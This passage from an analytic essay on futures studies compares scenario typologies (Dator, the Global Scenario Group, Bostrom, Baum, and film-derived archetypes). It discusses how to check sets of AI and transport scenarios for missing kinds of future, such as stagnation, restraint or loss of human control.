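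Counting each scenario once, by its condition at the target date, avoids the problem. A note can record how the scenario reached that condition. In Dator's fourth space future, self-sufficient communities form after a brief dark age, so it would count as discipline, with the earlier collapse recorded in the note.

### What is being sorted

Airbnb grew from a small start-up into a very large company, but Hines and colleagues observe that the big hotel firms survived and still operate much as they did before. The lodging business as a whole changed only modestly, even though the same events were enormous for Airbnb. A scenario can therefore belong to different archetypes depending on the level of classification, meaning whether the path being sorted is that of a company, an industry or something else.

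Hines and colleagues classify scenarios from the point of view of the whole field rather than of anyone in it. In one of the Dow scenarios, the main centres of chemical production move to the Middle East, Russia and Central Asia, and American and European firms lose much of their market. They class this as a new equilibrium for the industry, though an American manager who had just lost a factory might well call it a collapse.

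The two most useful levels for classifying AI scenarios are AI capability and society. If AI stops improving while the economy keeps expanding, the scenario is stagnation for AI and continued growth for society. Nearly every scenario about advanced AI is transformation for society, because machines that can do most human work would change almost everything else. Classifying scenarios only by what happens to society would group most of them together and hide large differences in what happened to the technology.

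Four invented cases show why both levels are needed. AI capability stops rising in 2030 in all of them:

1. In an AI winter, a period when progress and funding fade, researchers run out of ways to improve their models and investors move on. People keep using the existing models, and the economy grows as before.
2. In a treaty halt, governments forbid the training of anything more capable than the best models of 2030, and send inspectors to the data centres. Researchers know how to go further. The economy grows as before.
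3. In a surveillance state, the ruling party uses AI to watch everybody and freezes research, in case a better model helps its opponents. It hands out jobs, housing and travel permits according to loyalty to its creed.
4. In an economic crash, banks fail, governments cannot pay their staff and power cuts become normal. The old models still run in a few places, but nobody will pay for new ones.

| Case | AI capability | Society |
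|---|---|---|
| **AI winter** | Stagnation | Continued growth |
| **Treaty halt** | Restraint | Continued growth |
| **Surveillance state** | Restraint, imposed by a ruler | Discipline |
| **Economic crash** | Stagnation | Collapse |

Each of these four cases has a different pair of labels. Someone who looked only at the shape of AI progress would classify them all as discipline. Looking only at society would group the AI winter and the treaty halt together as variants of one family, even though a clever idea could end the winter, while the halt could end if a government cheated.

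Some of the labels are debatable. If the crash were an ordinary recession that ended after two years, society would still be on a path of continued growth, though the Houston definition of collapse might include such a recession. If the data centres closed and nobody could run even the old models, the crash would be a collapse at both levels. The treaty halt would be discipline for society too if it were part of a wider turn away from technology and growth. Writing down both labels and the reason for each at least makes clear what people disagree about.

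### Near, middle and far horizons

The target date can also change a scenario's label. Americans began to replace horses in the late 19th century, but Hines and colleagues write that cars did not fully dominate the landscape until the 1950s. Someone classifying American transport in 1910 might have seen an old system adapting to some new machines, whereas by 1955 the change was plainly a transformation.

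Futures researchers often divide time into three horizons: the present system, a period of transition, and a new system. Hines and colleagues usually set the first at three to five years, the second at about ten, and the third at anything later. In their projects, the baseline seemed to dominate the first horizon, collapse or new equilibrium the second, and transformation the third. They suspected that this sequence was common.

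To test the idea, they found more than 100 old scenario sets and kept 78, dropping any set with a scenario that fitted the archetypes poorly. They then judged which archetype best described what had happened to each topic. Only 25 of the sets had reached their target dates.

| Where the topic ended up | All 78 sets | The 25 that reached their target dates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 26 (33%) | 3 (12%) |
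| **Collapse** | 22 (28%) | 7 (28%) |
| **New equilibrium** | 21 (27%) | 9 (36%) |
| **Between collapse and new equilibrium** | 2 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| **Transformation** | 7 (9%) | 5 (20%) |

Hines and colleagues conclude that there is some evidence for the pattern. That evidence is weaker than it looks because they did not measure the horizons in years. Andy Hines, who led the study, explains in *Is collapse the most common pathway to transformation* that the team placed a topic in the first horizon if the baseline described it best, in the second if collapse or new equilibrium did, and in the third if transformation did. Under that rule, transformation could appear only in the third horizon.

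However, three of the seven topics that reached transformation came from sets that covered only ten years: South African politics from 1992 to 2002, agriculture from 2007 to 2017 and broadband demand from 2012 to 2022. Hines and colleagues usually place the middle horizon about ten years out.

The routes to transformation are more informative, because the rule did not determine them in advance. Five of the seven topics went through a new equilibrium, one went through something between a new equilibrium and collapse, and one went straight from the baseline. None went through a clear collapse. Hines had expected the opposite, on the theory that people make real changes only in a crisis. But seven cases are very few, and the result depends on the same doubtful distinction between collapse and new equilibrium.

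The study gives some reason to accept a set that leaves out transformation if it looks only three years ahead. The omission is harder to defend at ten years or more, since five of the 25 topics had transformed by their target dates, in sets that covered 10 to 16 years. That 20% is not a reliable general rate, because the sets were not a random sample and many came from Hines's own projects. Hines and colleagues also leave open whether information technology changes faster than other fields, which matters for AI scenarios with target dates only a few years away.

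A single year can change which label a set receives. One of the 25 sets, written for the InterContinental Hotels Group, covered the lodging business from 2009 to 2020, and the team judged that the business had ended the period in collapse. The pandemic emptied hotels around the world in 2020, and a set that stopped in 2019 would probably have received another label.

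## Other typologies and what each cannot register

The Houston patterns and the lines on a graph both come from Dator's four archetypes. Other researchers have drawn up typologies for different purposes, such as protecting the environment or imagining the next million years. A scenario set can cover every category in one typology and still miss one in another, so the result of an archetype check depends on which typology is used.

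### A typology for sustainability

In 1995 the Stockholm Environment Institute and the Tellus Institute, an American research organisation, brought together an international team called the Global Scenario Group. Its task was to study how the world could develop without ruining its environment. Gallopin, Hammond and colleagues (1997), in *Branch Points*, sorted the possibilities into three classes, with two variants in each:

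| Class | Variant | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Conventional Worlds** | Reference | Markets expand, and governments do little about poverty or pollution |
| | Policy Reform | Governments act together against poverty and pollution while the economy keeps growing |
| **Barbarization** | Breakdown | Civil order, markets and institutions collapse, and technology regresses |
| | Fortress World | Elites in guarded enclaves control an impoverished majority |
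| **Great Transitions** | Eco-communalism | People live in small, largely self-reliant communities |
| | New Sustainability Paradigm | A global civilisation keeps its cities and industry but gives up consumerism |

The classes differ in whether society changes fundamentally and, if it does, whether the change is for the better. In the Reference variant, ordinary growth expands the world economy from about $20 trillion in 1990 to $95 trillion in 2050, and the gap in average income between rich and poor regions widens from $18,000 to $55,000 per person.

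The two variants of Barbarization differ in kind. In Breakdown nobody can keep order, whereas in Fortress World elites keep it by force and put fresh water and mineral reserves under military control. In Dator's terms, Breakdown is collapse and Fortress World is probably an imposed form of discipline, although it might seem like collapse to the people it excludes.

This typology gives chosen limits a clearer place than most do. In the New Sustainability Paradigm, people in rich countries deliberately consume less and come to see showy consumption as primitive and in bad taste. But these limits come with greater equality, stronger communities and a new sense of global solidarity. If frightened governments banned one dangerous technology and changed nothing else, the scenario would have to go under Conventional Worlds, along with ordinary growth.

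Sorting futures by desirability also makes the label depend on the reader. A strict religious commonwealth might be a Great Transition to its members and Barbarization to a visitor. Gallopin and colleagues admit that they favor collective action on equality and ecology over unfettered markets. Dator's rule that no archetype is a best or worst case avoids this problem.

The largest gap is that Gallopin and colleagues have no class for a world that technology itself has remade. They treat technical progress as one of the trends from which every scenario starts, and "miracle" technologies appear only among the "sideswipes", their name for major surprises such as a world war or a pandemic. Yet they knew that technology was changing fast, noting that the number of transistors per microchip had grown about 100,000-fold and that information technology might displace some mental work, much as the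 Industrial Revolution had displaced some physical work.

### Three breakdowns among 160 scenarios

Fifteen years later, *Scenario Archetypes* (Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues, 2012) used this typology to sort other people's scenarios. The British team was working on a project to test whether today's designs for sustainable cities would still work in 40 years, and wanted to know whether it could use the Global Scenario Group's scenarios for the tests instead of writing another set.

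Hunt and colleagues found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011, and sorted more than 160 of them by comparing each story with the six variants. They began with matches that earlier researchers had proposed and added their own. The scenarios fitted well, though partly because, as they acknowledge, members of the Global Scenario Group had helped to write some of them and other scenario writers had borrowed from the group's work.

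Only three scenarios were classified as Breakdown. Each of the other five variants has at least 18 entries, and some entries represent several studies that used the same title.

Even three may be too many, because one of them is A2, from the IPCC's emissions scenarios, which Hunt and colleagues also list under Fortress World. A2 describes a fragmented world but, like the others in that set, no global disaster. The other two, "Diamonds" and "Decline to Disaster", do involve devastated ecosystems, economic depression and war.

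Some collapses may, however, be classified under other headings. In "Tribal Trading", a British government scenario, the global economy is severely damaged, infrastructure is falling apart, lawlessness is widespread and the state has lost much of its power. Hunt and colleagues put it under Eco-communalism, presumably because people live in small communities and travel by bicycle and horse. Dator would surely call it collapse. Reclassifying a few such scenarios would raise the count for Breakdown, but it would still be rare.

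Hunt and colleagues recommend keeping four of the six variants: Market Forces (the later name for Reference), Policy Reform, the New Sustainability Paradigm and Fortress World. They leave out Breakdown and Eco-communalism. Eco-communalism is common in the literature, so rarity cannot fully explain the omissions. The Global Scenario Group had never worked out detailed numbers for either variant, and Hunt and colleagues think an audience can cope with at most four scenarios.

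They give several further reasons for dropping Breakdown:

- **It is hard to use in a test.** The world might be "too far gone" for any sustainable design to help. This is a fair point when every option would fail equally, since the scenario then gives no reason to choose one over another. But a well with a hand pump would outlast one with an electric pump, and a planner could learn that only by testing both in a collapse.
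- **It can begin in any scenario.** They mention the riots in Los Angeles in the 1990s and in Britain in 2011. Those riots lasted only days, whereas Gallopin and colleagues write that Breakdown could persist for many decades. If collapse can start anywhere, that also seems a reason to test for it more often.
- **People cannot imagine living in it.** Hunt and colleagues suspect that the four variants they keep are popular because audiences can picture them. They also suggest that authors neglect Breakdown because it is "the world we would least like to consider possible".

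The last remark is the best argument against their own proposal, at least for anyone checking a set of scenarios for gaps. It matches Dator's experience that clients avoid collapse, and if dislike explains the shortage, the shortage is little evidence of how likely collapse is. Dropping an unused category makes sense when cataloguing scenarios but not when looking for missing ones, because a typology that includes only the futures authors like to write about can't be used to find the ones they left out.

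Four variants may still have been the right choice for the project, which had to compare buildings and water systems in front of local audiences. The shorter list becomes a problem if someone treats it as a description of everything that could happen.

### The optimists about technology

Hunt and colleagues also summarise an earlier review, by Morita and colleagues, of 124 scenarios from 48 sources published between 1980 and 1999. The last column shows the matching variants:

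| Morita's group | Sub-groups and number of scenarios | Total | Global Scenario Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current trends** | High growth 14, conventional 12, economy paramount 9, shift of power to Asia 5 | 40 | Market Forces, Policy Reform |
| **Sustainable development** | "Our common future" 21, low consumption 16 | 37 | New Sustainability Paradigm, Eco-communalism |
| **High-tech optimist** | "Cybertopia" 16, "technotopia" 5 | 21 | None |
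| **Pessimistic** | Fractured world 9, breakdown 5, chaos 4, conservative 2 | 20 | Fortress World, Breakdown |

The totals add up to 118, and Hunt and colleagues do not account for the other six. Breakdown and chaos together make up nine of the 118, or 8%, compared with less than 2% for Breakdown in the later collection. The two teams sorted scenarios by different rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how often collapse appears depends on whose scenarios one collects.

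The high-tech optimists are a bigger problem for the Global Scenario Group's typology, because none of its six variants corresponds to them. In cybertopia, information and communication technology makes a diverse, individualistic and innovative world possible. In technotopia, technology solves most of humanity's problems. The two together account for 18% of the scenarios in the table, slightly more than all the pessimists.

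Others besides Morita's team found such a group. A 2009 review of 35 land-use scenarios for Natural England, a government conservation agency, included one called "Technological Age". Hardin Tibbs's 1999 family tree of scenarios included "Silicon Switzerland", where everybody belongs to the elite and life has been downloaded to silicon.

Hunt and colleagues argue that a separate technology archetype is perhaps unnecessary, because we already live in a technological age and technology is part of all the other archetypes. Policy Reform and the New Sustainability Paradigm both have the best equipment available. What matters is why people adopt it and how they behave afterwards.

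This works well for their subject. Efficient taps might spread under Policy Reform because the law requires them, but people might still use as much water as before. In the New Sustainability Paradigm, people choose to use less, perhaps 80 litres a day each. The poor in Fortress World might use as little, but only because they cannot get more. A researcher who grouped these futures by their taps or water bills would miss whether law, choice or lack of access lay behind them.

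The argument assumes that people stay in charge and merely decide which equipment to install, so it is much weaker for advanced AI. A machine that can do most human work changes what people are needed for, and it might make many of the decisions itself. People's reasons for adopting it would still matter, but its capabilities would matter too.

Suppose a study publishes three AI scenarios. In the first, companies sell superhuman AI to anyone who can pay, and the economy booms. In the second, a small elite uses it to guard its wealth against everybody else. In the third, governments share out the proceeds and people devote themselves to music and their neighbours. The set passes a check against Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions because it has a scenario for each.

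Yet AI overtakes humans in all three scenarios. The study has no scenario in which researchers get stuck or governments forbid further progress. An AI winter and a treaty halt would probably both go under Conventional Worlds, next to the boom. The Global Scenario Group's typology is still useful for labelling what happens to society, because it distinguishes scenarios by who benefits from AI.

### Humanity in the very long run

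Typologies by researchers who study human extinction give technology a much larger place. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, considers how the basic conditions of human life might change over periods as long as 100,000 years. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, describes four families:

- **Extinction:** humanity dies out and leaves no successor.
- **Recurrent collapse:** civilisation falls and recovers again and again.
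- **Plateau:** technological development levels off, either near its present level or somewhat above it.
- **Posthumanity:** technology or economic growth changes the human condition radically, for example because people live for an extremely long time or exist as software.

Continued growth is missing from Bostrom's typology because he doesn't treat it as a final outcome. He calculates that the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100 if the economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, and he expects such growth to lead eventually to posthumanity unless something stops it.

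A single collapse followed by recovery has no family either. Bostrom calls such a disaster "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He thinks civilisation would eventually recover and then continue towards one of the four outcomes. He finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity could survive but never rebuild from.

His recurrent collapse therefore requires that something bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everybody, and that no civilisation learn how to prevent it. Bostrom doubts such a pattern could last. If each cycle had a 5% chance of ending in extinction or posthumanity, the chance of the pattern surviving *n* cycles would be 0.95ⁿ, which is about 49% after 14 cycles and less than 1% after 100. The pattern could go on forever only if the chance of its ending shrank towards zero quickly enough with each cycle.

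Chosen restraint appears in the paper as one of three possible causes of a plateau. Bostrom rejects the idea that the laws of physics rule out a posthuman condition. He also thinks it unlikely that technical difficulty would block every route to one, since biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI would all have to fail. The remaining possibility is that humanity decides to stop, which he calls relinquishment. He sees four difficulties with it:

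1. Enough people would have to turn against technological progress, which at present seems inexorable.
2. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement.
3. It would have to survive for tens of thousands of years or more.
4. The means of enforcing it, such as global surveillance or mind control, might change human life so much that the result would itself count as posthuman.

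These are serious objections to a permanent halt, but they matter much less for a scenario that ends in 2040, because a treaty that lasted 30 years and then failed would still have governed the whole period. Thirty years is almost negligible on Bostrom's timescale. His plateau also groups stagnation with restraint, as sorting by shape does.

Bostrom's typology also makes it hard to classify a scenario in which only one technology is halted. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. For example, if we stopped AI research but continued with everything else, general progress would sooner or later make it possible to build AI with very little effort. Bostrom allows that the conjecture may have exceptions, but if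 it is broadly right, banning one technology only delays it, and his typology has no separate family for delays.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, look even further ahead, to a million, a billion or a trillion years from now. In their four classes, civilisation stays roughly level (status quo), shrinks (catastrophe), expands through technological transformation, or expands into space (astronomical expansion).

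They think that scenarios outside the four classes are unlikely, but they do not claim that each scenario fits only one. For example, a technological breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to the settlement of other planets.

Baum and colleagues disagree with Bostrom about recovery from a collapse. They distinguish three kinds of catastrophe: those that kill everyone, those that leave survivors with neither farming nor industry, and those that destroy only industry. They expect survivors to return to farming in most cases. A return to industry is more doubtful, because we have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels, and because ancient China, Greece, India and Rome had learning and trade but never industrialised. Baum and colleagues tentatively think that survivors who had farming but no industry would be about as likely to regain industry as not.

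An analyst who cares only about the distant future can leave out collapses short of extinction if civilisation nearly always recovers from them, but should treat them as a separate outcome if it often doesn't. Either way, a collapse in 2035 would matter a great deal to a government planning for 2040.

None of the four classes is specifically for restraint. The paper comes closest to mentioning it in the discussion of catastrophe, where survivors might blame industry for the disaster and refuse to rebuild it. A worldwide halt to AI might fit the status quo class, since civilisation would look much as it does now. But Baum and colleagues exclude radical changes to underlying trends from that class, and stopping a rapidly advancing technology would arguably be such a change.

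Technological transformation includes both futures in which technology ends poverty and disease and futures in which whoever controls the machines enslaves everyone else, making most lives worse than no life at all. Baum and colleagues suggest drawing the bad cases as an upside-down growth curve, with values below zero. Anyone using the classes to check for missing scenarios would have to separate the good and bad cases themselves, whereas the Global Scenario Group's typology already separates them.

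### Sorting by role

Clement Bezold calls the Institute for Alternative Futures' mix of expected, challenging and visionary scenarios "aspirational futures". The scenarios differ in role. The challenging one covers what could go wrong and how people might respond, while the visionary ones describe conditions the group would like to see and different ways of reaching them.

The roles help an organisation work out what it wants, but they do not determine what happens in the scenarios. In the expected scenario, driverless taxis might carry 40% of trips, and in the challenging one, a price war might bankrupt half the operators. In one visionary scenario, every resident could get free rides, and in the other, empty car parks could become gardens. These four scenarios fill all the roles, but none includes a ban by voters.

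A set with one scenario for each of Dator's archetypes could still contain only bleak futures. Checking the set against Bezold's roles could show a group that it has no visionary scenario, and the group might then add a future worth working towards.

### The typologies side by side

Some placements in the table below are debatable. The New Sustainability Paradigm could count as a "high spirit" transformation under Dator's 1998 definition, but that would still leave the Global Scenario Group without a technological transformation. The table omits Morita's "fractured world" because it could be growing or collapsing, and Bostrom's plateau because it covers stagnation as well as restraint. For Bezold, "empty" means the role does not require a scenario of that kind, although a client may write one.

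| Typology | Continued growth | Collapse | Discipline | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global Scenario Group, six variants** | Reference, Policy Reform | Breakdown | Fortress World, Eco-communalism, New Sustainability Paradigm | **Empty** |
| **The four that Hunt and colleagues keep** | Market Forces, Policy Reform | **Empty** | Fortress World, New Sustainability Paradigm | **Empty** |
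| **Morita's groups** | Current trends, "our common future" | Breakdown, chaos | Low consumption | High-tech optimist |
| **Bostrom** | **Empty** | Extinction, recurrent collapse | **Empty** | Posthumanity |
| **Baum and colleagues** | Status quo | Catastrophe | **Empty** | Technological transformation, astronomical expansion |
| **Bezold's roles** | Expected | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |

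## Whether any short list covers every future

The column headings in the table of typologies were Dator's four archetypes, so the table could not reveal a gap in his list. Stagnation has no clear place among the four, and there may be other omissions. An archetype check that finds nothing missing therefore proves that a set of scenarios is complete only if the list itself is complete.

An argument for that assumption would go like this:

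1. People's images of the future fall into a few natural groups.
2. Those groups cover everything that people imagine.
3. Whatever can happen, somebody has already imagined, at least in outline.
4. Therefore the groups cover everything that can happen.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But Dator collected images, so his evidence bears only on the first two.

### What four piles of images can show

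Dator is a little more careful about his piles than people who cite him. He writes that "most" images fell very naturally into one pile, but that some seemed to overlap two or more. He also excludes two kinds of image, the "flat" ones and what he calls "que sera, sera", the belief that the future is in God's hands and that even thinking about it may be blasphemous.

He never published a sorting procedure that another researcher could repeat. Such a procedure would need a fixed sample of images, written rules for each pile, at least two people sorting separately, and a heading for images that fit nowhere. Counting the images under that heading would show whether four piles are enough.

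Dator sorted images of the future into four broad groups by his own judgement, but later users have made the result sound firmer than it is. Felknor and colleagues, for example, write that the archetypes rest on "decades of cross-cultural investigation", which led to the conclusion that images from across the world fit the four groups.

Even a perfect test would show only how often people imagine a kind of future, not how likely it is to happen. Suppose a researcher draws 300 images at random and all of them fit the four piles. If 1% of all images were of a fifth kind, the chance of drawing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She could be fairly confident that a fifth kind makes up less than 1% of what people imagine.

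Dator's rule that the four are equally likely moves from images to events, and he gives no argument for that step.

The best defence of the third premise is that broad families can cover many surprises. Dator's 2009 list of possible causes of collapse includes "new and renewed pandemics". Cherryflava's *Science fiction can help us explore the future better*, a blog post written during the Covid pandemic, claims that two years earlier nobody could have suggested in a scenario workshop that a pandemic would shut down economies and have everyone ordering groceries through apps. Details such as the grocery apps might have been hard to foresee, but people had already imagined the general kind of event.

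Dator leaves out flat images of the future, which he says were once dominant in societies that changed slowly or not at all. A scholar who collected and sorted every image of the future in Europe in 1300 would probably have ended up with piles for an unchanged world, the Last Judgement, famine and plague, and perhaps the return of a golden age. There would probably have been no pile for centuries of economic growth, which Dator now finds to be the most common image, so Dator's method would have missed one of the largest changes in history.

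We may be in a better position than that scholar, because we know how often earlier generations were surprised and we have a large literature of speculation. That is a reason to expect fewer omissions, though a short list may still leave something out.

### Lists that are complete by definition

Logic alone can provide a complete list of possible futures, without anyone studying images of the future. For example, in 2040 driverless taxis will carry a larger share of trips than they do now, a smaller share, or the same share. These three outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility.

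Hines and colleagues describe archetypes as common "patterns or shapes of change", but Dator's four shapes overlap and don't fit every future well. The disjointed line that represents transformation also ends up higher, lower or level, so it overlaps with the other three. A line that swings smoothly up and down has no break and fits none of the four very well. Comparing only the start and the end would solve both problems, but transformation would no longer be a separate outcome.

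The bigger difficulty is that a future involves many quantities, each with its own curve. If the city also tracks its population, its average income and the share of residents who can afford a taxi, there are four quantities with three outcomes each, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The list of shapes is complete for each quantity but doesn't help anyone decide which quantities to track. Some of the most important changes involve things nobody is measuring yet. A planner in 1990 who extended every curve in the transport statistics would have missed journeys booked by smartphone, because the statistics had no curve for them.

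Yes-or-no questions can produce a short list that covers every future, but only with broad headings. For example, one could ask whether the taxis are still running in 2040 and, if not, whether somebody with the power to stop them decided to. Every scenario then fits under one of three headings. However, "still running" includes both a city where everyone rides cheaply and one where the taxi company has replaced the council. Further questions would separate these cases, but ten questions could produce 1,024 headings, too many for a short list.

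A short list can be complete by definition or say something specific about each future, but it is hard to do both. "Growth" and "not growth" is a complete list, but it is nearly useless for noticing that a set of scenarios has none with a ban. Dator's archetypes are more useful because each comes with reasons for expecting or wanting that future, but being specific also means they can leave something out. Adding the heading "none of these" makes any list complete, and it is worth including in a check because the scenarios that fall under it show where the list is weak.

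### Testing the four against documents and films

Few people have tried to test the list. Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, used a text-analysis algorithm to extract material for each archetype from documents about the future, and tried it on the future of work. They wanted to save scenario writers time, and report that the method does so without making the scenarios worse. However, they started from Dator's four archetypes as "predetermined" futures, so their results cannot show whether there should be a fifth.

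Alessandro Fergnani then tried a different approach with Zhaoli Song, a colleague at the National University of Singapore. In *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films* (2020), they object that Dator's method is widely used although it has "never been rigorously tested". They would test it by checking whether four archetypes are enough to explain the variation in what people imagine.

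The main paper, *The six scenario archetypes framework* (2020), analysed 140 science fiction films set in the future. It used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the material instead of starting with a list, and found six archetypes. The table below compares them with Dator's four. The descriptions condense the definitions that Cherryflava reprints, and the last column is a judgement that others could dispute.

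| Film archetype | What happens | Nearest of Dator's four |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth & Decay** | Corporations may even run the police, technology advances, and society shows signs of decay | Continued growth |
| **Threats & New Hopes** | Life is much as it is today until a catastrophe approaches and governments unite against it | None |
| **Wasteworlds** | A catastrophe has left scattered survivors, who barter and fight over scarce resources | Collapse |
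| **The Powers That Be** | Progress resumes after a catastrophe, under a dictatorship that uses technology to control people | Discipline, imposed by a ruler |
| **Disarray** | Crime, war, poverty, infertility or disease plagues a society that still functions | None, though close to collapse |
| **Inversion** | A superior civilisation, agent or organism overtakes or subjugates humanity | None |

Inversion is the most serious gap. Dator's transformation is about people becoming something new, and he writes that it "anticipates and welcomes" the change. In Inversion, people stay as they are but are no longer in charge. Some Inversion films could count as collapse. In *A Quiet Place*, for example, monsters hunt the last survivors, and Dator does list invasion as a cause of collapse. But Fergnani and Song also include in Inversion a creator or supervisor that humans ought not to interfere with,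 and such a being need not cause a collapse.

A machine that took over government without hurting anyone would also fit their definition. Dator would presumably call that transformation and group it with futures in which people use similar machines for their own ends. Anyone sorting AI scenarios should at least note who is in control, because Dator's list does not require that distinction.

Disarray is less of a problem. It falls between continued growth and Dator's version of collapse, but it fits easily into the Houston version, which includes dysfunction. The example of disarray is *Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have babies.

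Threats & New Hopes describes a plot rather than an outcome. If the rescue succeeds, life presumably goes on as before, and if it fails, the result is collapse or extinction. A check that sorts scenarios by the state of the world at the target date therefore does not need a separate category for it.

None of the six film archetypes, in turn, has an obvious place for people who choose to live within limits, or for a transformation that its inhabitants enjoy. A set of scenarios could match all six and still leave out most of what Dator means by discipline.

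### Whether films are a fair sample

Those omissions probably reflect what works in film more than what people can imagine. The Pudding (2024), a site that publishes visual essays, quotes Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*: "If you imagine a future that's wonderful, you don't have a story." A commune that limits its energy use and gets along well wouldn't give a film much of a story either.

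Montazami (2021), in *A Comparative Study of the Images of the Future*, interviewed 14 university graduates in Iran and Taiwan about ten science fiction blockbusters and the futures they would prefer. Most of the films showed dark futures very unlike those the graduates hoped for, and few contained anything that could be developed into a preferable future. Fourteen graduates are too few to represent two countries, but their answers suggest that a collection of blockbusters leaves out images of the future that people hold.

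*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* adds that such stories are mainly meant to entertain and that their writers are usually not scientists or engineers. It warns against applying ideas from classic science fiction directly to real problems, and notes that technical papers occasionally cite Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

Films also tend to leave out technologies that disappoint. Lee (2021), in *Beyond archetypes*, cites the historian David Edgerton's point that most innovations fail. In one of Lee's counterexamples, from David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*, people find they dislike being seen on video calls, companies sell them masks and filters, and the business eventually fails. Another is Bruno Latour's *Aramis*, about a driverless transit system that Paris developed for years and then abandoned. Both are much closer to stagnation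 than to any of the six archetypes.

Lee, a novelist and researcher, objects to the whole project. He thinks it is a "profound misunderstanding" of fiction to suppose that coding films can reveal the images in the human imagination. He points out that the Growth & Decay archetype includes *Her*, *Blade Runner* and *Avatar*, and doubts that one label can adequately describe all three.

This seems right as literary criticism, but it is less damaging to an archetype check, which has to ignore most of what makes a story distinctive to compare it with others. However, a label can also hide a difference in outcome. In *Her*, the artificial companions eventually leave humanity behind, which has little to do with either growth or decay.

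The sample is also fairly small for finding rare futures. If one science fiction film in a hundred showed a particular kind of future, a random sample of 140 films would miss it about 24% of the time (0.99¹⁴⁰). The real chance of missing it could be much higher, since studios choose films they expect to sell.

### Asking people directly

Studying what ordinary people imagine may not avoid these problems, because their ideas can also come from films. *Instant Futures* analysed 88 stories by students about undesirable futures and found that their motifs, such as a polluted world or the rationing of vital resources, often came in the same combinations as in well-known fiction. Five of the study's seven categories take their names from popular works, including *Wall-E*. The stories were bleak because the task asked for undesirable futures. But if people borrow their images from the same few works,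 adding more people to the sample provides less new evidence than it would if they had imagined their futures independently.

In *Myths of the future and scenario archetypes*, Boschetti, Price and Walker (2016) surveyed 950 Australians online and identified five views of the future, which they call myths: social crisis, eco-crisis, techno-optimism, power and economic inequality, and social transformation.

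Some of these resemble Dator's piles. The two crises are close to his collapse pile, and techno-optimism could belong to either continued growth or transformation. Social transformation might be the "high spirit" kind of transformation, or discipline if people reorganise their lives around shared values. Power and economic inequality is the hardest to place. Dator's second space future, with its billionaires and gigantic underclass, counts as continued growth, but someone worried about inequality would probably not see growth as the main point.

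None of the survey's five myths is plainly continued growth, which is surprising if that is the most common image of the future. Dator may have found it so often because he read so many official documents. The myths also reflect people's concerns and attitudes, not only what they expect. One person could fear an ecological crisis and still have faith in technology, but a scenario has only one outcome at a given date. So although the survey suggests that the public would not naturally divide up the future as Dator does, it doesn't show that there are five kinds of future.

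### Are the four Western, or out of date?

Some critics think the problem is who imagines the futures. *Futures beyond dystopia* (1998) objects that most methods for studying the future do not encourage people to question their basic assumptions, such as economic growth and the dominance of Western thinking. Bisht (2017) argues that a Western perspective "colonises" most work on the future, and used workshops to develop an alternative way of writing scenarios, adapted from the Indian storytelling tradition of Kaavad. *Value archetypes in future scenarios*, which covers scenarios for international biodiversity assessments, cites research on how a scenario's values depend on whose voices its designers include.

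None of these is aimed specifically at Dator's four, and he can partly defend them because his examples of discipline come from several cultures and religions, including the worldwide Muslim community. Researchers in Asia have also found the list worth using and rethinking. The Journal of Futures Studies (2013) devoted part of an issue to Dator's work. One article in that issue reinterprets him through the Daoist thinker Zhuangzi, and another applies the four futures to the Panatag Shoal, a reef that both China and the Philippines claim.

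The criticism is more convincing for the images that Dator excluded. Beliefs that the world will stay much as it is, or that God alone will decide its future, have been common in many societies. Dator leaves out flat images because he thinks them dangerously misleading in a time of rapid change. He may be right, but a list that claims to cover what people imagine should include such images whether or not they are sensible. Cyclical futures, in which growth and ruin keep replacing each other, also have no pile of their own, although the idea is old in both Indian and Greek thought.

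For an archetype check, it matters whether a culture imagines a different outcome or values the same outcome differently. Dator defines collapse partly as a fall to a "lower" stage of "development", and his quotation marks suggest that he knew the words were loaded. If an island loses its airport and its tourists and goes back to fishing, an economist might see collapse and the islanders might see a return to a proper way of life. The set contains the scenario either way, so the disagreement is about its label. It is more serious if the team misses a future because nobody like the islanders took part, and a list of four headings may not reveal that omission.

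The charge that the four archetypes are out of date is harder to assess. *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009) observes that images of the future change over time and that Dator "compressed" the range into four. Dator agrees that the mix changes. He wrote in 2009 that since the previous year's economic crisis, collapse had almost become the new "official" view for some people. But that made an existing archetype more common and did not add a new one. Inversion may be the best candidate for a newer archetype, although stories about creatures that overthrow humanity are much older than Dator's list.

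### What an incomplete list can still find

Dator's list can reveal a gap in a set of scenarios even if the list itself is incomplete. A set has a gap if it leaves out even one kind of future that is possible and matters to the decision. For example, the list can help planners notice that they have no scenario in which driverless taxis are banned, even if the list has no heading for taxis that fail in the snow.

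A clean result is much weaker evidence. It shows that the set has at least one scenario under each heading of that list, as the person sorting them understood the headings. This rules out some common faults, such as having three scenarios that differ only in how much growth they assume. It would prove that no family of scenarios is missing only if the list contained every family, and neither Dator's sorting nor the studies of films and surveys can establish that.

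Using a second list helps, especially if other people drew it up from different material. Dator also read science fiction, so his list and the film archetypes are not fully independent, but they differ enough to be useful together. Suppose the transport department has written a scenario for each of Dator's four archetypes. Comparing these with the six film archetypes shows that none of them resembles Inversion. A local version of Inversion might be a city where the software that dispatches the taxis also controls the traffic lights, road charges and bus timetables, and the council can't overrule it without bringing the streets to a halt. Keeping the bus depots would not help much by then. The department would need a contract that lets the council take back control while the city can still run without the software.

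## How the check is run, and what it found in environmental scenarios

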